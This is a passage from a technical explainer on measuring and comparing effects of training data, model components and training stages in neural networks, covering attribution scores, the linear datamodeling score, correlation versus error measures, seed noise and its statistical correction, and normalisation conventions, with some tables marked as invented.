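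The researchers measured the effect of each removal on the loss for each of 487 held-out passages. For each passage, they averaged the 50 measured effects of each removal and ranked the removals by that average. They then compared this ranking with the ranking by predicted influence, which they had also averaged over the 50 full-data models. The mean rank correlation was 0.397 for LoRIF (95% interval 0.385 to 0.408) and 0.365 for LoGRA (95% interval 0.353 to 0.377).

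The effect of a single training example on a language model can therefore be measured, at least when each example is a thousandth of the data. The intervals are narrower than the real uncertainty because the researchers resampled only the passages and kept the same 50 removals and 50 seeds. The experiment also can't separate errors in the scores from seed noise that remained after averaging. It included no unpaired runs, so we don't know how much the pairing helped.

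Larger removals need far fewer seeds. Li and colleagues also trained GPT-2-small on 232,585 blocks of Wikipedia text and removed groups of blocks that LoRIF ranked highest or lowest for a given query. They used ten queries and only three paired seeds, and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token.

| Blocks removed | Change in perplexity, highest-ranked blocks removed | Change in perplexity, lowest-ranked blocks removed |
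|---|---|---|
| 128 (0.06%) | +0.87 | −0.07 |
| 1% | +2.87 | −0.68 |
| 10% | +7.87 | −2.65 |
| 25% | +13.11 | −4.25 |

Models trained on fewer blocks also took fewer training steps, so these changes partly reflect shorter training. Shorter training can't explain the gap between the two columns, because removing the highest-ranked blocks shortened training as much as removing the lowest-ranked ones. With 128 blocks removed, the gap is already 0.95. But these blocks were chosen for their extreme rankings, and removing 128 random ones would probably have had a much smaller effect.

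Three seeds were too few to distinguish between the effects of the smallest groups. The difference between the damage from removing LoRIF's top 128 blocks and the damage from removing LoGRA's was −0.02, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.05. An experiment can therefore have enough runs to detect a group's effect but too few to establish which of two groups matters more.

### Early training magnifies small changes

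Pairing works only if the paired runs stay similar. Removing an example changes at least one update, and later training may magnify that change until the runs have little in common. Kwok and colleagues measured how strongly training magnifies such changes at different times.

Like Liu and colleagues, they altered the weights of one of two copies and then trained both on identical batches. The researchers used two kinds of perturbation, both scaled relative to the size of the network's weights at initialisation:

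- A batch perturbation moves the weights along the gradient of one randomly drawn batch, much like one extra training step.
- A Gaussian perturbation moves the weights in a random direction, with the same proportions between layers as the random initialisation.

The researchers compared the copies at the end of training in four ways. The first measure is the ordinary distance between the two sets of weights. The second, the loss barrier, is the most that the loss rises above a linear interpolation between the two copies' losses as the weights move in a straight line from one copy to the other. A barrier near zero suggests that both copies ended in the same valley of the loss surface. The third is the same barrier, measured after reordering one copy's neurons to match the other's as closely as possible, since two networks can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order.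 The fourth, angular CKA, compares the copies' activations near the output for the same images, on a scale from zero for identical patterns to a right angle for unrelated ones.

For a small image classifier, a batch perturbation of 0.01% at initialisation produced a large barrier between the trained copies, and so did changing a single weight. The same perturbations had much less effect when applied only 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through training, only perturbations of about 10% of the initial scale produced any barrier. Reordering the neurons didn't lower the barriers, and copies with larger barriers between them also differed more in their activations, so the copies had probably learned different functions rather than rearranged versions of the same one.

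Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, ran a similar experiment with a perturbation of size 10⁻⁷ and found the same pattern in two image classifiers. They also measured how often the two copies gave different answers on test images. In one classifier, perturbations up to about step 2,500 led to large barriers and frequent disagreement later on, and perturbations after that had far less effect. In the other, this early sensitive period was shorter, ending somewhere between steps 100 and 500.

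A network's sensitivity to randomness also depends on how researchers train it. Kwok and colleagues found that training was more stable with a slower increase in the learning rate at the start, larger batches, and a wider network with fewer layers, and less stable with the Adam optimiser and weight decay. No combination they tried removed the sensitivity at initialisation. Pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones, but more pre-training didn't always help. When they fine-tuned the language model BERT on two language-understanding tasks, the checkpoint with the most pre-training had the largest barriers.

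For removed data, this suggests that pairing will be least useful for networks trained from scratch, where even one altered update near the start can make the runs diverge. Removing an example often alters an early update, because if training passes over the data 100 times, the first 0.5% of training covers half of the examples. Pairing should work better when researchers fine-tune a stable pre-trained model, or when they remove an example only from a late step.

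The four measures have no sign, and none of them measures an effect on a readout like the Canberra margin. Two networks separated by a loss barrier may still give "Canberra" the same lead over "Sydney". The measures also don't always agree. Loss barriers and the distance between weights rose together in the image classifiers trained from scratch, but showed little or no relation in fine-tuned language models. Because both copies received identical batches, the experiment contains no chance variation to compare the divergence with, and it can't show whether the response would be similar with different later batches.

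### Does a checkpoint respond the same way twice?

Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, measured that missing variation. The preprint has a single author and covers one small task, in which a one-layer transformer learns to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 97.

Truong tested the effect of a pulse of weight decay, the setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. The pulse tripled weight decay for 200 steps from a given checkpoint and then restored it. Truong ran this test three times on each of 114 checkpoints from 20 runs. Each time, one copy of the checkpoint received the pulse and a control copy didn't. Both copies trained on the same batches, which differed between repeats. The response was the base-10 logarithm of the pulsed copy's test loss minus that of the control's.

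This design separates two kinds of variation. Responses differ between checkpoints, and they also differ between repeats from the same checkpoint. The reproducibility score is

ρ = variance between checkpoints / (variance between checkpoints + variance between repeats)

Truong first removed lasting differences between runs, so the score wouldn't count them as differences between checkpoints. After 500 steps, the variance was 0.1334 between checkpoints and 0.00945 between repeats, which gives a score of 0.934, with a 95% interval from 0.894 to 0.967. A difference of one standard deviation changed the ratio of the two losses by a factor of about 2.3 between checkpoints and about 1.25 between repeats.

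The score fell to 0.594 after 1,000 steps and 0.531 after 2,000. Both variances grew over this period, but the variance between repeats grew much faster than the variance between checkpoints. At 2,000 steps, nearly half of the variation in a single measured response came from the batches that happened to follow the checkpoint. Averaging the three repeats would raise the 2,000-step score to about 0.77, if the repeats are independent.

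A score of 0.934 means that differences between checkpoints are easy to distinguish from the variation between repeats. It doesn't mean that the pulse had a large effect. If loss rose exactly tenfold at every checkpoint, the effect would be large, but the variance between checkpoints would be zero, and so would the score.

Truong fixed the selection rule, the readout and the 500-step horizon before training the 20 runs, and checked that repeated control runs matched bit for bit. These precautions make the figure credible for this setting. But models trained on this kind of arithmetic often change unusually abruptly from memorising to generalising, and Truong warns that the reproducibility may depend on that change. A checkpoint of a large language model therefore might not score as high.

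A response that is reproducible within one run may also be hard to carry over to another. Truong used fifteen measurements of each checkpoint's weights, activations and gradients to look for checkpoints in other runs that would respond similarly. The measurements appeared to improve the matches by 16.1% over using only the size of the weights and the losses. But when Truong shuffled the extra information between runs, 30% of the shuffled versions did at least as well. Within runs, the same measurements helped predict the response.

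### What dividing by the noise would mean

A natural way to put the three effects on one scale is to divide each by its noise. For the Canberra model, invented but plausible spreads would give the following results:

| Effect | What differs between repeats | Standard deviation | Effect / standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing the head, one prompt: 0.6 | Nothing | 0 | Undefined |
| Zeroing the head, average over many capitals: 0.6 | The country in the prompt | 0.4 | 1.5 |
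| Removing the article, independent seeds: 0.02 | All random choices, separately in each run | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| Removing the article, paired seeds: 0.02 | All random choices, shared within a pair | 0.042 | 0.5 |
| Skipping the question-and-answer stage, always from the same checkpoint: 1.5 | The order of the data in that stage | 0.15 | 10 |

For the head, the ratio measures how consistent the effect is across countries. For the article, it compares the effect with the difference between unrelated models if the seeds are independent, and measures how consistent the effect is from run to run if they are paired. For the stage, it includes only the randomness after one checkpoint. Repeating the first stage with new seeds as well would probably increase the spread and lower the ratio.

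In this table, pairing makes the article look ten times as important, although its average effect is the same in both rows. The time of measurement can matter as much. In Truong's experiment, the variation between repeats grew quickly with the number of steps, so the same pulse would have a different ratio after 500 steps than after 2,000.

Dividing by the standard error instead would be worse, because the standard error shrinks as the researcher adds runs. The article's effect is two standard errors from zero with 1,800 independent runs on each side, and four with 7,200. That ratio is useful for deciding whether an effect exists, but it partly reflects how many runs the researcher did.

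The researcher could also divide all three effects by the same number, such as the standard deviation of the margin between full training runs on the same data, which is 0.3 logits here. The head's effect would then be 2, the stage's 5 and the article's 0.07. These numbers are clear in meaning, since a value of 2 means that ablating the head moves the margin by twice that standard deviation. But the proportions between the effects don't change. The stage still has 2.5 times the effect of the head and 75 times that of the article, and these proportions still depend on the size of each unit, the damage from ablation and the chance to recover.

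## What does a correlation score compare, and what does it leave out?

Researchers test attribution scores for training data, components and stages by correlating predicted effects with measured effects. The result always lies between −1 and 1, but this shared range doesn't by itself provide the common scale that is missing from raw effects and noise ratios. If the scores for articles reach a correlation of 0.5 and the scores for heads reach 0.7, that doesn't show that the heads matter more. It may not even show that we can predict their effects better, because that conclusion requires conditions that published figures rarely meet.

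### The linear datamodeling score

For training data, the usual test is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. Sung Min Park and colleagues introduced it in 2023 together with TRAK, an attribution method based on compressed gradients. For a fixed query, a researcher computes the LDS as follows:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, all of the same size.
2. Train models on each subset with several seeds, and average the readout over the seeds.
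3. Predict the readout for each subset by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in it.
4. Rank the subsets by their actual readouts, and again by their predicted readouts.
5. Compute the correlation between the two rankings.

The researcher then repeats this for other queries with the same trained models and averages the correlations. Training the models takes a lot of compute. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) used 12,000 trained image classifiers to study the score on one dataset, with 40 seeds for each of 300 subsets.

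The LDS tests only additive predictions because step 3 adds up individual scores. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes models that predict the readout for a whole subset directly. On a task with twelve groups of data, one such model's direct predictions had a rank correlation of 0.164 with the actual results, while the LDS, which uses only a score for each group, was 0.031.

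### Five subsets and four sets of predictions

Researchers use three kinds of correlation:

- Pearson correlation is the covariance of the predicted and actual values, divided by the product of their standard deviations. It equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line.
- Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so it equals 1 whenever the two orders agree. The LDS uses this one.
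- Kendall correlation looks at every pair of subsets. It is the share of pairs that the predictions put in the right order minus the share that they put in the wrong order.

Suppose the researcher with the Canberra model trains on five random subsets of the data, and the margin falls by a different amount each time. The table shows these drops, in logits, next to four invented sets of predictions.

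| Subset | Actual fall | Ten times too large | One logit too high | Squared | Two values swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.2 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.04 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.3 | 3 | 1.3 | 0.09 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.5 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| E | 0.9 | 9 | 1.9 | 0.81 | 0.9 |

Three other measures take the size of the predictions into account. The regression slope comes from fitting a straight line that predicts the actual values from the predicted ones. A slope of 1 means that differences between the predictions have the right size, and a slope of 0.1 means that they are ten times too large. The mean squared error is the average squared gap between the predicted and actual values. The relative error compares the predictions with the simplest possible guess, that nothing changes:

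relative error = sum of (predicted − actual)² / sum of actual²

A relative error of 0 is perfect, and anything above 1 is worse than predicting no change at all.

| Predictions | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall | Slope | Mean squared error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times too large | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 19.4 | 81 |
| One logit too high | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 4.2 |
| Squared | 0.98 | 1 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.030 | 0.12 |
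| Two values swapped | 0.98 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.004 | 0.02 |

As *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* points out, any strictly increasing transformation of the predictions leaves a rank correlation unchanged. The predictions that are ten times too large have perfect correlations, but their squared error is 81 times that of predicting no change. The predictions with two swapped values have the lowest rank correlations and by far the smallest error. The slope shows the wrong scale but not the constant error of one logit, so it is best to report it with one of the error measures.

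The correlations would also stay the same if every actual fall were a thousand times smaller. A high LDS therefore shows that the scores rank the subsets correctly, but not that the choice of training data affects the margin much.

### Predicting one training run exactly

The highest published LDS values come from *MAGIC*, in which Ilyas and Engstrom calculate how one particular model's readout depends on its training data. They give every training example a weight of 1 and find the derivative of the final readout with respect to each weight. Removing an example changes its weight from 1 to 0, so the predicted effect of removing a group is minus the sum of its members' derivatives.

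To find the derivatives, the method works backwards through training. It starts with the gradient of the readout at the final weights. At each step, it calculates how much the examples in that step's batch affect the readout, and how the readout depends on the state of the model just before the step. Adding up an example's contributions over all steps gives its derivative. This takes about three to five times as much compute as training the model, and each query needs its own backward pass. The method also requires that training respond smoothly to small changes in the data, which many standard training procedures don't do without adjustment.

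Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the training data and retrained with the same initial weights and data order. Their method's LDS was 0.96 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small images, and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions. Earlier methods scored about 0.25 on the image classifier and did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B. Part of that gap may arise because the earlier methods estimate the average effect over many runs, while this test used a single run.

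The scores became less accurate as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, with a lower LDS at 20%. A derivative describes the effect of small changes to the full dataset, and removing a fifth of the data is a larger change. How quickly the scores lose accuracy depends on the setting. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) repeated the exact calculation on another CIFAR-10 classifier and measured an LDS of 0.91 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. For a small language model fine-tuned on children's stories, the LDS was above 0.99 at both levels.

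*MAGIC* also gives a real example of the problem of scale. Its predictions were close to the true losses in absolute terms. The predictions of two well-known alternatives, TRAK and EK-FAC (an approximation to influence functions), had the wrong order of magnitude, so Ilyas and Engstrom rescaled them to fit on the same plot. Rescaling doesn't affect the LDS.

### When correlation and error disagree

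Chen and colleagues looked for a way to calculate these derivatives for many queries with less computation. One backward pass can handle a weighted combination of queries, so they chose a small number of combinations and used the results to estimate the derivatives for every query. They evaluated each method by its LDS and its error against the exact derivatives. Unlike the relative error above, theirs includes a square root, but estimating every derivative as zero still gives an error of 1.

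The table shows the results for 500 test images and 50 backward passes. MAGE and SPELL are the paper's own methods, and the other three are simpler alternatives.

| Method | Relative error | LDS, 1% of data removed |
|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Principal components of the query gradients | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Random combinations of queries | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| SPELL | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| 50 single queries | 0.92 | 0.22 |

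The method with the second-lowest error has the lowest LDS, and the one with the highest LDS has the second-highest error. Chen and colleagues trace the disagreement to differences between queries. The overall size of the derivatives varied by 8.6 orders of magnitude across 1,000 test images, and a quarter of the images accounted for 99.2% of the total squared size. A method can therefore have a very low overall error by getting that quarter right and ignoring the rest, whereas the LDS gives every image equal weight.

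Even a measure that keeps magnitude needs a rule for combining queries. With 500 backward passes for the 1,000 images, MAGE had an overall error of 0.0045, but the error was 0.447 when calculated separately for each image and then averaged. The averaged error is more useful for questions about typical queries, and the overall error is more useful for questions about the total amount of influence.

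### Predicting the ablation of many components

Shah and colleagues tested COAR, their regression method, in a way that closely resembles the LDS. For each test image, they drew random sets of components, zeroed the weights in each set, and recorded the margin. They then fitted a linear regression to the margins, as in datamodels, with one score for each component.

The researchers ran 50,000 ablations on the small CIFAR-10 classifier, each using a random set of 10% of the filters. They ran 100,000 on a larger classifier, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs, with 5% of the filters in each set.

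To test the scores, Shah and colleagues ablated new random sets and calculated the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual margins for each image. The average over images was 0.74 for the small classifier when they ablated 10% of the filters, 0.70 at 12.5% and 0.68 at 15%. For the ResNet-50, it was 0.65 at 5%. Squaring a Pearson correlation gives the share of the variance that the predictions can account for after the best rescaling, so 0.65 corresponds to about 42%.

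The best alternative to COAR for the ResNet-50 reached a correlation of only 0.34. It scored each filter by ablating that filter alone and measuring the change in the margin. Those measurements are exact for single filters, but the test removes about 1,100 filters at once, and a filter's effect on the intact model is a poor guide to its effect when so many others are missing. COAR instead fits its scores to ablations of the same kind as those in the test.

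COAR fits its regression to measured margins, so its scores are also in logits and should have roughly the right scale for ablations of the size used in fitting. Datamodels have the same advantage. A method that uses no measured effects has no way to correct its scale.

Scores that have only a moderate correlation over random sets can still predict well for carefully chosen ones. Shah and colleagues used the scores to search for filters whose ablation would lower accuracy on one class of images without affecting the others. Zeroing eight of the 22,720 filters lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy on chain-link fences from 66% to 20% but preserved its overall accuracy. They also trained a classifier on images with a planted blue square, which led it to label images containing the square as aeroplanes. Ablating 25 components chosen by score raised its accuracy on these images from 37% to 84%.

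### Following a skipped update to the end of training

For stages, Zhang, Du and colleagues estimate effects with what they call the AA-Score. It predicts how the final model would differ if some training steps had been skipped, without retraining. For the simplest kind of training, in which each step moves the weights against the gradient, the calculation has three parts:

difference just after the step = the update made in that step

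difference after each later step = (1 − learning rate × curvature) × difference before it

estimated effect = gradient of the readout at the end of training × final difference

In a real network, the difference is a vector with one entry per weight, and the curvature is the Hessian of the loss on that step's batch. The full method also tracks weight decay and the optimiser's momentum.

In a network with a single weight, a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 2, skipping an update of 0.10 changes the weight by that amount, and each later step multiplies the difference by 0.8. After ten steps, only 0.011 remains. If the readout changes by 3 for each unit of weight, the estimated effect is 0.03. With a curvature of −2, each step multiplies the difference by 1.2, so it grows to 0.62 after ten steps and the estimated effect is 1.9. The same update can therefore have a much smaller or larger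 effect depending on the training that follows it.

The score for a stage is the sum of the scores for its steps. Only the last part of the calculation involves the query, so a researcher can follow the updates once and reuse the result for any query or readout.

All of this assumes that the run without the stage stays close to the original run. Zhang, Du and colleagues prove a bound on the error:

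error ≤ ½ × *L* × *D*² × e^(2ηΛ(*K* − *s*))

Here *D* is the total size of the changes the stage's steps made at the time, η is the largest learning rate, Λ limits how fast a small difference can grow, and *K* − *s* is the number of steps from the start of the stage to the end of training. *L* is a constant that depends on the curvature of the loss and the readout. If ηΛ is 0.001, the exponential factor is about 7 for a stage that starts 1,000 steps before the end and about 22,000 for one that starts 5,000 steps before the end. A stage of 5,000 equal-sized steps also has 5,000 times the *D* of a single step, so its *D*² is 25 million times larger.

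This is a worst case, and the actual errors may be far smaller. To measure the accuracy of the score, Zhang, Du and colleagues trained models in three stages, each on a different kind of data. They skipped one stage at a time, retrained, and correlated the predicted effects with the actual ones:

| Data | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
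| Online comments | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

On handwritten digits, the average correlation was about 0.95. The bound suggests that early stages should be harder to predict, which fits the results for faces but not those for X-rays. The retraining also restarted the optimiser after the skipped stage. The score does not model this restart, which may explain some of the disagreement.

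### The correlations run over different things

The figures for stages are higher than COAR's 0.65, but they measure something different. Zhang, Du and colleagues hold the stage fixed and correlate over test points. A high value means that the score correctly predicts which test points the stage helped most. The correlation doesn't test whether the score ranks the stages correctly. Suppose the predictions for the Canberra model's second stage are exactly right for every capital, and the predictions for its first stage are all ten times too large. Both stages then have a correlation of 1, but a comparison between them could be badly wrong.

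A high correlation may also be easier to get over test points. Some test points respond strongly to any change in training, and a score that identifies them can correlate well even if it contains little information about the stage itself. Chen and colleagues found that the size of the gradient at a test image ranked images by overall influence almost perfectly (Spearman correlation of 0.999 on CIFAR-10). The AA-Score includes that gradient as a factor, so if a stage helps nearly all test points, the gradient alone might produce a substantial correlation. This can't raise the LDS, because the LDS compares subsets for one query at a time.

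Zhang, Du and colleagues divided training on the photographs of faces into ten stages and scored each one for how much it led a blonde-hair classifier to predict gender instead. Skipping the two highest-scoring stages lowered the log-likelihood of the gender label by 0.113, and skipping the lowest-scoring stage raised it by 0.086. Both changes were in the predicted direction, but two comparisons aren't enough to show how accurately the scores rank all ten stages.

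Even for training data, two standard tests can give different results. In their paper on *dattri*, a software library for data attribution, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) evaluated nine methods with the LDS and with leave-one-out correlation, which is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing single examples. For neural networks, all nine did about as well as random scores on leave-one-out correlation, but six did better than random on the LDS, and TRAK did much better. Training noise can hide accurate predictions of effects as small as those of removing one example, so these results don't show that the methods work for groups but fail for single examples.

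For components, the correlation also depends on the replacement value. *FlyHack* (2026) studies a visual model whose wiring follows a map of the connections in a brain. The researchers intervened on each connection separately and calculated Spearman correlations across connections. For one behaviour, scores that estimate the effect of zero ablation had a correlation of 0.777 with its actual effect, but only 0.218 with the effect of replacing each connection's signal with its value from another input. When the researchers recalculated the scores for that replacement, the correlation rose to 0.638.

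The mismatch had much less effect on how well the scores identified the 20 most important connections. The chance that a top-20 connection scored higher than a randomly chosen connection outside the top 20 fell from 0.936 to 0.927. Scores with a low correlation over all connections can therefore still identify the most important ones well.

| Work | What varies | What stays fixed | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
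| *MAGIC* | Random 1% of training data removed | Query and seed | 0.96 and 0.97 |
| Deng and colleagues | Single training example removed | Query | About random for neural networks |
| Shah and colleagues | Random 5% or 10% of components ablated | Image and model | 0.65 and 0.74 |
| *FlyHack* | Single connection ablated | Behaviour and model | 0.777 for matched zero ablation |
| Zhang, Du and colleagues | Test point | Stage | 0.55 to 0.98, apart from digits |

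### Training noise lowers the score

Randomness in training adds noise to most LDS figures, because they compare predictions with an average over only a few seeds. COAR's figures avoid this noise because they come from a single finished model.

Vary and colleagues work out how much this lowers the correlation. For a given query, let *F* be the readout for a subset, averaged over infinitely many seeds. With *R* seeds, the researcher observes *F* plus some leftover noise. The noise is unrelated to the attribution scores, so on average it doesn't change the covariance between predicted and observed readouts. It does increase the variance of the observed readouts:

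variance of observed readouts = variance of *F* + (variance between seeds) / *R*

A Pearson correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so the larger variance makes it smaller. Dividing both terms by the variance of *F* gives

observed correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ / *R*)

where λ is the noise-to-signal ratio, the variance between seeds divided by the variance between subsets. More subsets don't help, because the formula already describes the result with infinitely many of them.

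Vary and colleagues estimated λ in three settings, using random halves of the training data as subsets. The median λ over queries was 3.43 for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. It was 0.19 for the language model BERT on QNLI, a task of judging whether a sentence answers a question, and 0.39 for GPT-2-small on Wikipedia text. The table shows what a true correlation of 0.60 would look like in each setting.

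| Seeds per subset | CIFAR-10 | QNLI | Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

With the usual five seeds, the same true accuracy gives a correlation score of 0.46 on CIFAR-10 and 0.59 on QNLI. The difference comes only from noise, but a reader comparing the two scores would think the method works much better on language. The large ratio for CIFAR-10 may be due to training from scratch, since the two language models started from fixed pre-trained weights.

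The ratio λ also depends on how much data the researcher removes. If effects are additive, a formula from Chen and colleagues gives a variance between subsets proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the fraction removed. Removing 1% of the data instead of half makes this variance about 25 times smaller. If the variance between seeds stayed the same, λ on CIFAR-10 would rise from 3.43 to about 87, and a true correlation of 0.60 would appear as 0.14 with five seeds. This is an extrapolation, but it explains why a test that removes 1% of the data is practical with a fixed seed, as in *MAGIC*, and very difficult when the seed varies.

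Noise doesn't bias the slope of actual on predicted values, because the slope depends on their covariance and the variance of the predictions, but squared error includes all of the noise. On CIFAR-10 with five seeds, even perfect predictions of *F* would have 41% of the squared error of guessing the average readout for every subset. Researchers therefore need to subtract the noise variance before reporting squared error.

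### Correcting for noise

Vary and colleagues remove the effect of noise with a method that the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed in 1904. Models trained on the same subset differ only because of their seeds, so the researcher estimates the variance between seeds from those differences. If that variance is 3.43 and the variance of *F* on CIFAR-10 is 1, the five-seed averages have a variance of 1 + 3.43/5 = 1.686. The researcher subtracts 3.43/5 from 1.686 and uses the remaining 1 to calculate the correlation.

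The correction needs at least two seeds per subset. On CIFAR-10, two seeds with the correction gave much less bias than twenty seeds without it. Using fewer seeds per subset also allows more subsets for the same number of training runs. Without the correction, the researcher has to choose between too few seeds, which lowers the correlation, and too few subsets, which makes it imprecise. When the noise is large, though, the subtraction can leave a variance near or below zero, which makes the corrected value unreliable.

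The formula applies to Pearson correlations, but the LDS uses Spearman. If the predicted and actual readouts follow a joint normal distribution, the two are related by

Spearman = (6 / π) × arcsin(Pearson / 2)

A Pearson correlation of 0.60 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of 0.58. Across 220 combinations of dataset, method and amount of averaging that Vary and colleagues tested, the average results stayed within 0.006 of what this conversion predicts, so it adds little error in those settings.

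Attribution scores are noisy too, because most methods calculate them from particular trained models. Averaging the scores over several models reduces this noise, and the same kind of formula predicts by how much. From two models, Vary and colleagues could usually forecast the LDS of a larger group to within 0.008. This forecast has a different purpose from the correction above. It makes sense to remove noise in the retrained models from a method's grade, because the attribution method doesn't cause that noise. But noise in the scores is a fault of the method, and anyone using scores from a single model should know how accurate they are.

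### Correcting for too few subsets

A Spearman correlation from a small number of subsets is too close to zero on average, even if there is no training noise. With *M* subsets, its expected value is

((*M* − 2) × Spearman + 3 × Kendall) / (*M* + 1)

where both correlations are the true ones. Kendall correlations are usually closer to zero than Spearman correlations, so they pull the result down. For normally distributed data with a true Spearman correlation of 0.50, the Kendall correlation is about 0.35. The expected result is then 0.41 with four subsets and 0.49 with 32.

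Vary and colleagues reverse this formula, using a result that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1948:

corrected Spearman = ((*M* + 1) × measured Spearman − 3 × measured Kendall) / (*M* − 2)

Averaging over 2,000 queries partly cancels random errors but doesn't remove the bias, which has the same direction for nearly all of the queries. On CIFAR-10, the corrected estimate with 32 subsets was as accurate as the ordinary one with 96. With only four subsets, the corrected estimate's typical error was 3.2% of the value from all 300 subsets.

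The correction works on average over many draws and queries, but it can be misleading for a single small sample. In the invented example with two swapped predictions, it raises the Spearman correlation from 0.9 to exactly 1, although the order is still wrong.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

Published figures don't show whether the effects of articles, heads or stages are easiest to predict, because the studies above use different models and readouts and compute their correlations over different things. A fair comparison would use the same model, queries and readout throughout. For each query, it would compute the correlation over random sets of articles to leave out, heads to ablate or stages to skip.

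The fraction removed should also be the same, because it affects accuracy in two opposing ways. Removing little keeps the model close to the original, where derivatives and single-unit effects predict well, but makes the signal small relative to any training noise. Removing half does the opposite. Since removing a tenth of the heads may disturb the model much more or less than removing a tenth of the articles, it would be better to test several fractions. Stages also offer few combinations to test. With ten stages, there are only ten ways to skip one and 252 ways to skip five.

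Training noise should be handled the same way for data, heads and training stages. Comparing an uncorrected five-seed LDS with a correlation from zero ablation, for example, would make data attribution look worse than it is. One option is to study a single model throughout and fix the seed for every retraining. This suits heads and stages, whose effects researchers usually define for one model, and *MAGIC* does the same for data. Another option is to study averages over many models and apply the noise correction, which would require training many models, matching heads across them and ablating the matched heads in each one.

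Suppose the Canberra researcher meets all these conditions and finds correlations of 0.9 for heads and 0.6 for articles. The head scores are better predictions, but the articles could still matter more. If the margin varies by 0.1 logits between random sets of heads and by 0.5 logits between random sets of articles, the choice of articles makes five times as much difference in this test. To show this, the researcher has to report each correlation with the spread of the actual effects in logits and the relative error of the predictions.

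## Do the usual normalisations agree on which effect is largest?

Researchers often rescale effects before comparing them, but the usual methods, though each suits some purpose, can put the same effects in different orders. One can divide an effect by the share of the data or model removed, by the spread of effects from random removals, or by the effect of removing everything, or replace it with its rank.

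### One set of measurements, four orders

Suppose a larger version of the Canberra model has 144 attention heads and a margin of 4.0. The researcher removes 1% of the training documents, ablates one head, and skips 5% of the training steps, starting from the full model each time. For comparison, they also try many random interventions of the same size, using a random 1% of documents, a random head, or a random 5% of steps. Finally, they remove all the documents, all the heads, or all the steps. The numbers are invented, and we assume the researcher has averaged over enough seeds to remove training noise.

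| | 1% of documents | One head | 5% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in margin | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Matched random interventions, mean fall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Matched random interventions, standard deviation | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Fall after removing everything of that kind | 4.0 | 9.0 | 4.0 |

Four common conventions give these results:

| Convention | Documents | Head | Steps | Order, largest first |
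|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw fall | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | Head, steps, documents |
| Fall per 1% removed | 0.30 | 1.30 | 0.12 | Head, documents, steps |
| Standard deviations of random interventions | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | Documents, head, steps |
| Fraction of the full-removal effect | 7.5% | 10% | 15% | Steps, head, documents |

The four conventions rank the three effects in four of the six possible orders, and the documents, the head and the steps each come first at least once. Measurement error doesn't cause the disagreement, because every row uses the same exact numbers.

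### Dividing by the amount removed

Comparing the raw falls requires no further assumptions, but the result applies only to these particular interventions. If the researcher had removed 5% of the documents, removing them might have had the largest effect.

Dividing each effect by the share removed is an attempt to correct for this. One head is 1/144 of the heads, or 0.69%, so its fall per 1% removed is 0.90 / 0.69 = 1.30 logits. As before, effects don't grow in proportion to the share removed. At 0.30 logits per 1%, removing all the documents would produce a fall of 30 logits, but the actual fall is only 4.

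The result also depends on how the researcher measures size. Suppose the removed documents are long and contain 3% of the training tokens. Their effect is then 0.10 per 1% of tokens, so they rank below the steps.

Dividing an effect by the size of its cause is still useful, because a large effect is often more interesting when its cause is small. *Standardized or simple effect size* (Baguley, 2009), a paper on reporting psychological experiments, discusses this ratio under the name "causal efficacy". The ratio is easy to interpret when the causes have the same unit, such as two doses of caffeine or two groups of documents.

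### Dividing by the spread of random interventions

The standardised score is

score = (effect − mean effect of random interventions) / standard deviation of their effects

Comparing an effect with those of random interventions of the same kind and size measures how unusual it is. If the random effects follow a normal distribution, about 16% of random sets of steps would lower the margin by at least 0.60, so the effect of the chosen steps is not unusual. Only about 0.13% of random document removals would lower the margin by at least 0.30.

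The documents have the highest score because most other documents matter very little for this query. Their effect is unusual for documents but still small. Ablating a random head typically moves the margin further, up or down, than removing these documents does.

The score also depends on how the researcher found the unit. Among 144 heads with normally distributed effects, we would expect about three to score above 2.0 by chance, so a score of 2.0 would be unimpressive if the researcher tested every head and picked the best one. There are vastly more possible sets containing 1% of the documents, so a good search should find sets that score far above 3.0. To compare the two scores fairly, we would need to know how many alternatives the researcher searched in each case.

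### Dividing by the effect of removing everything

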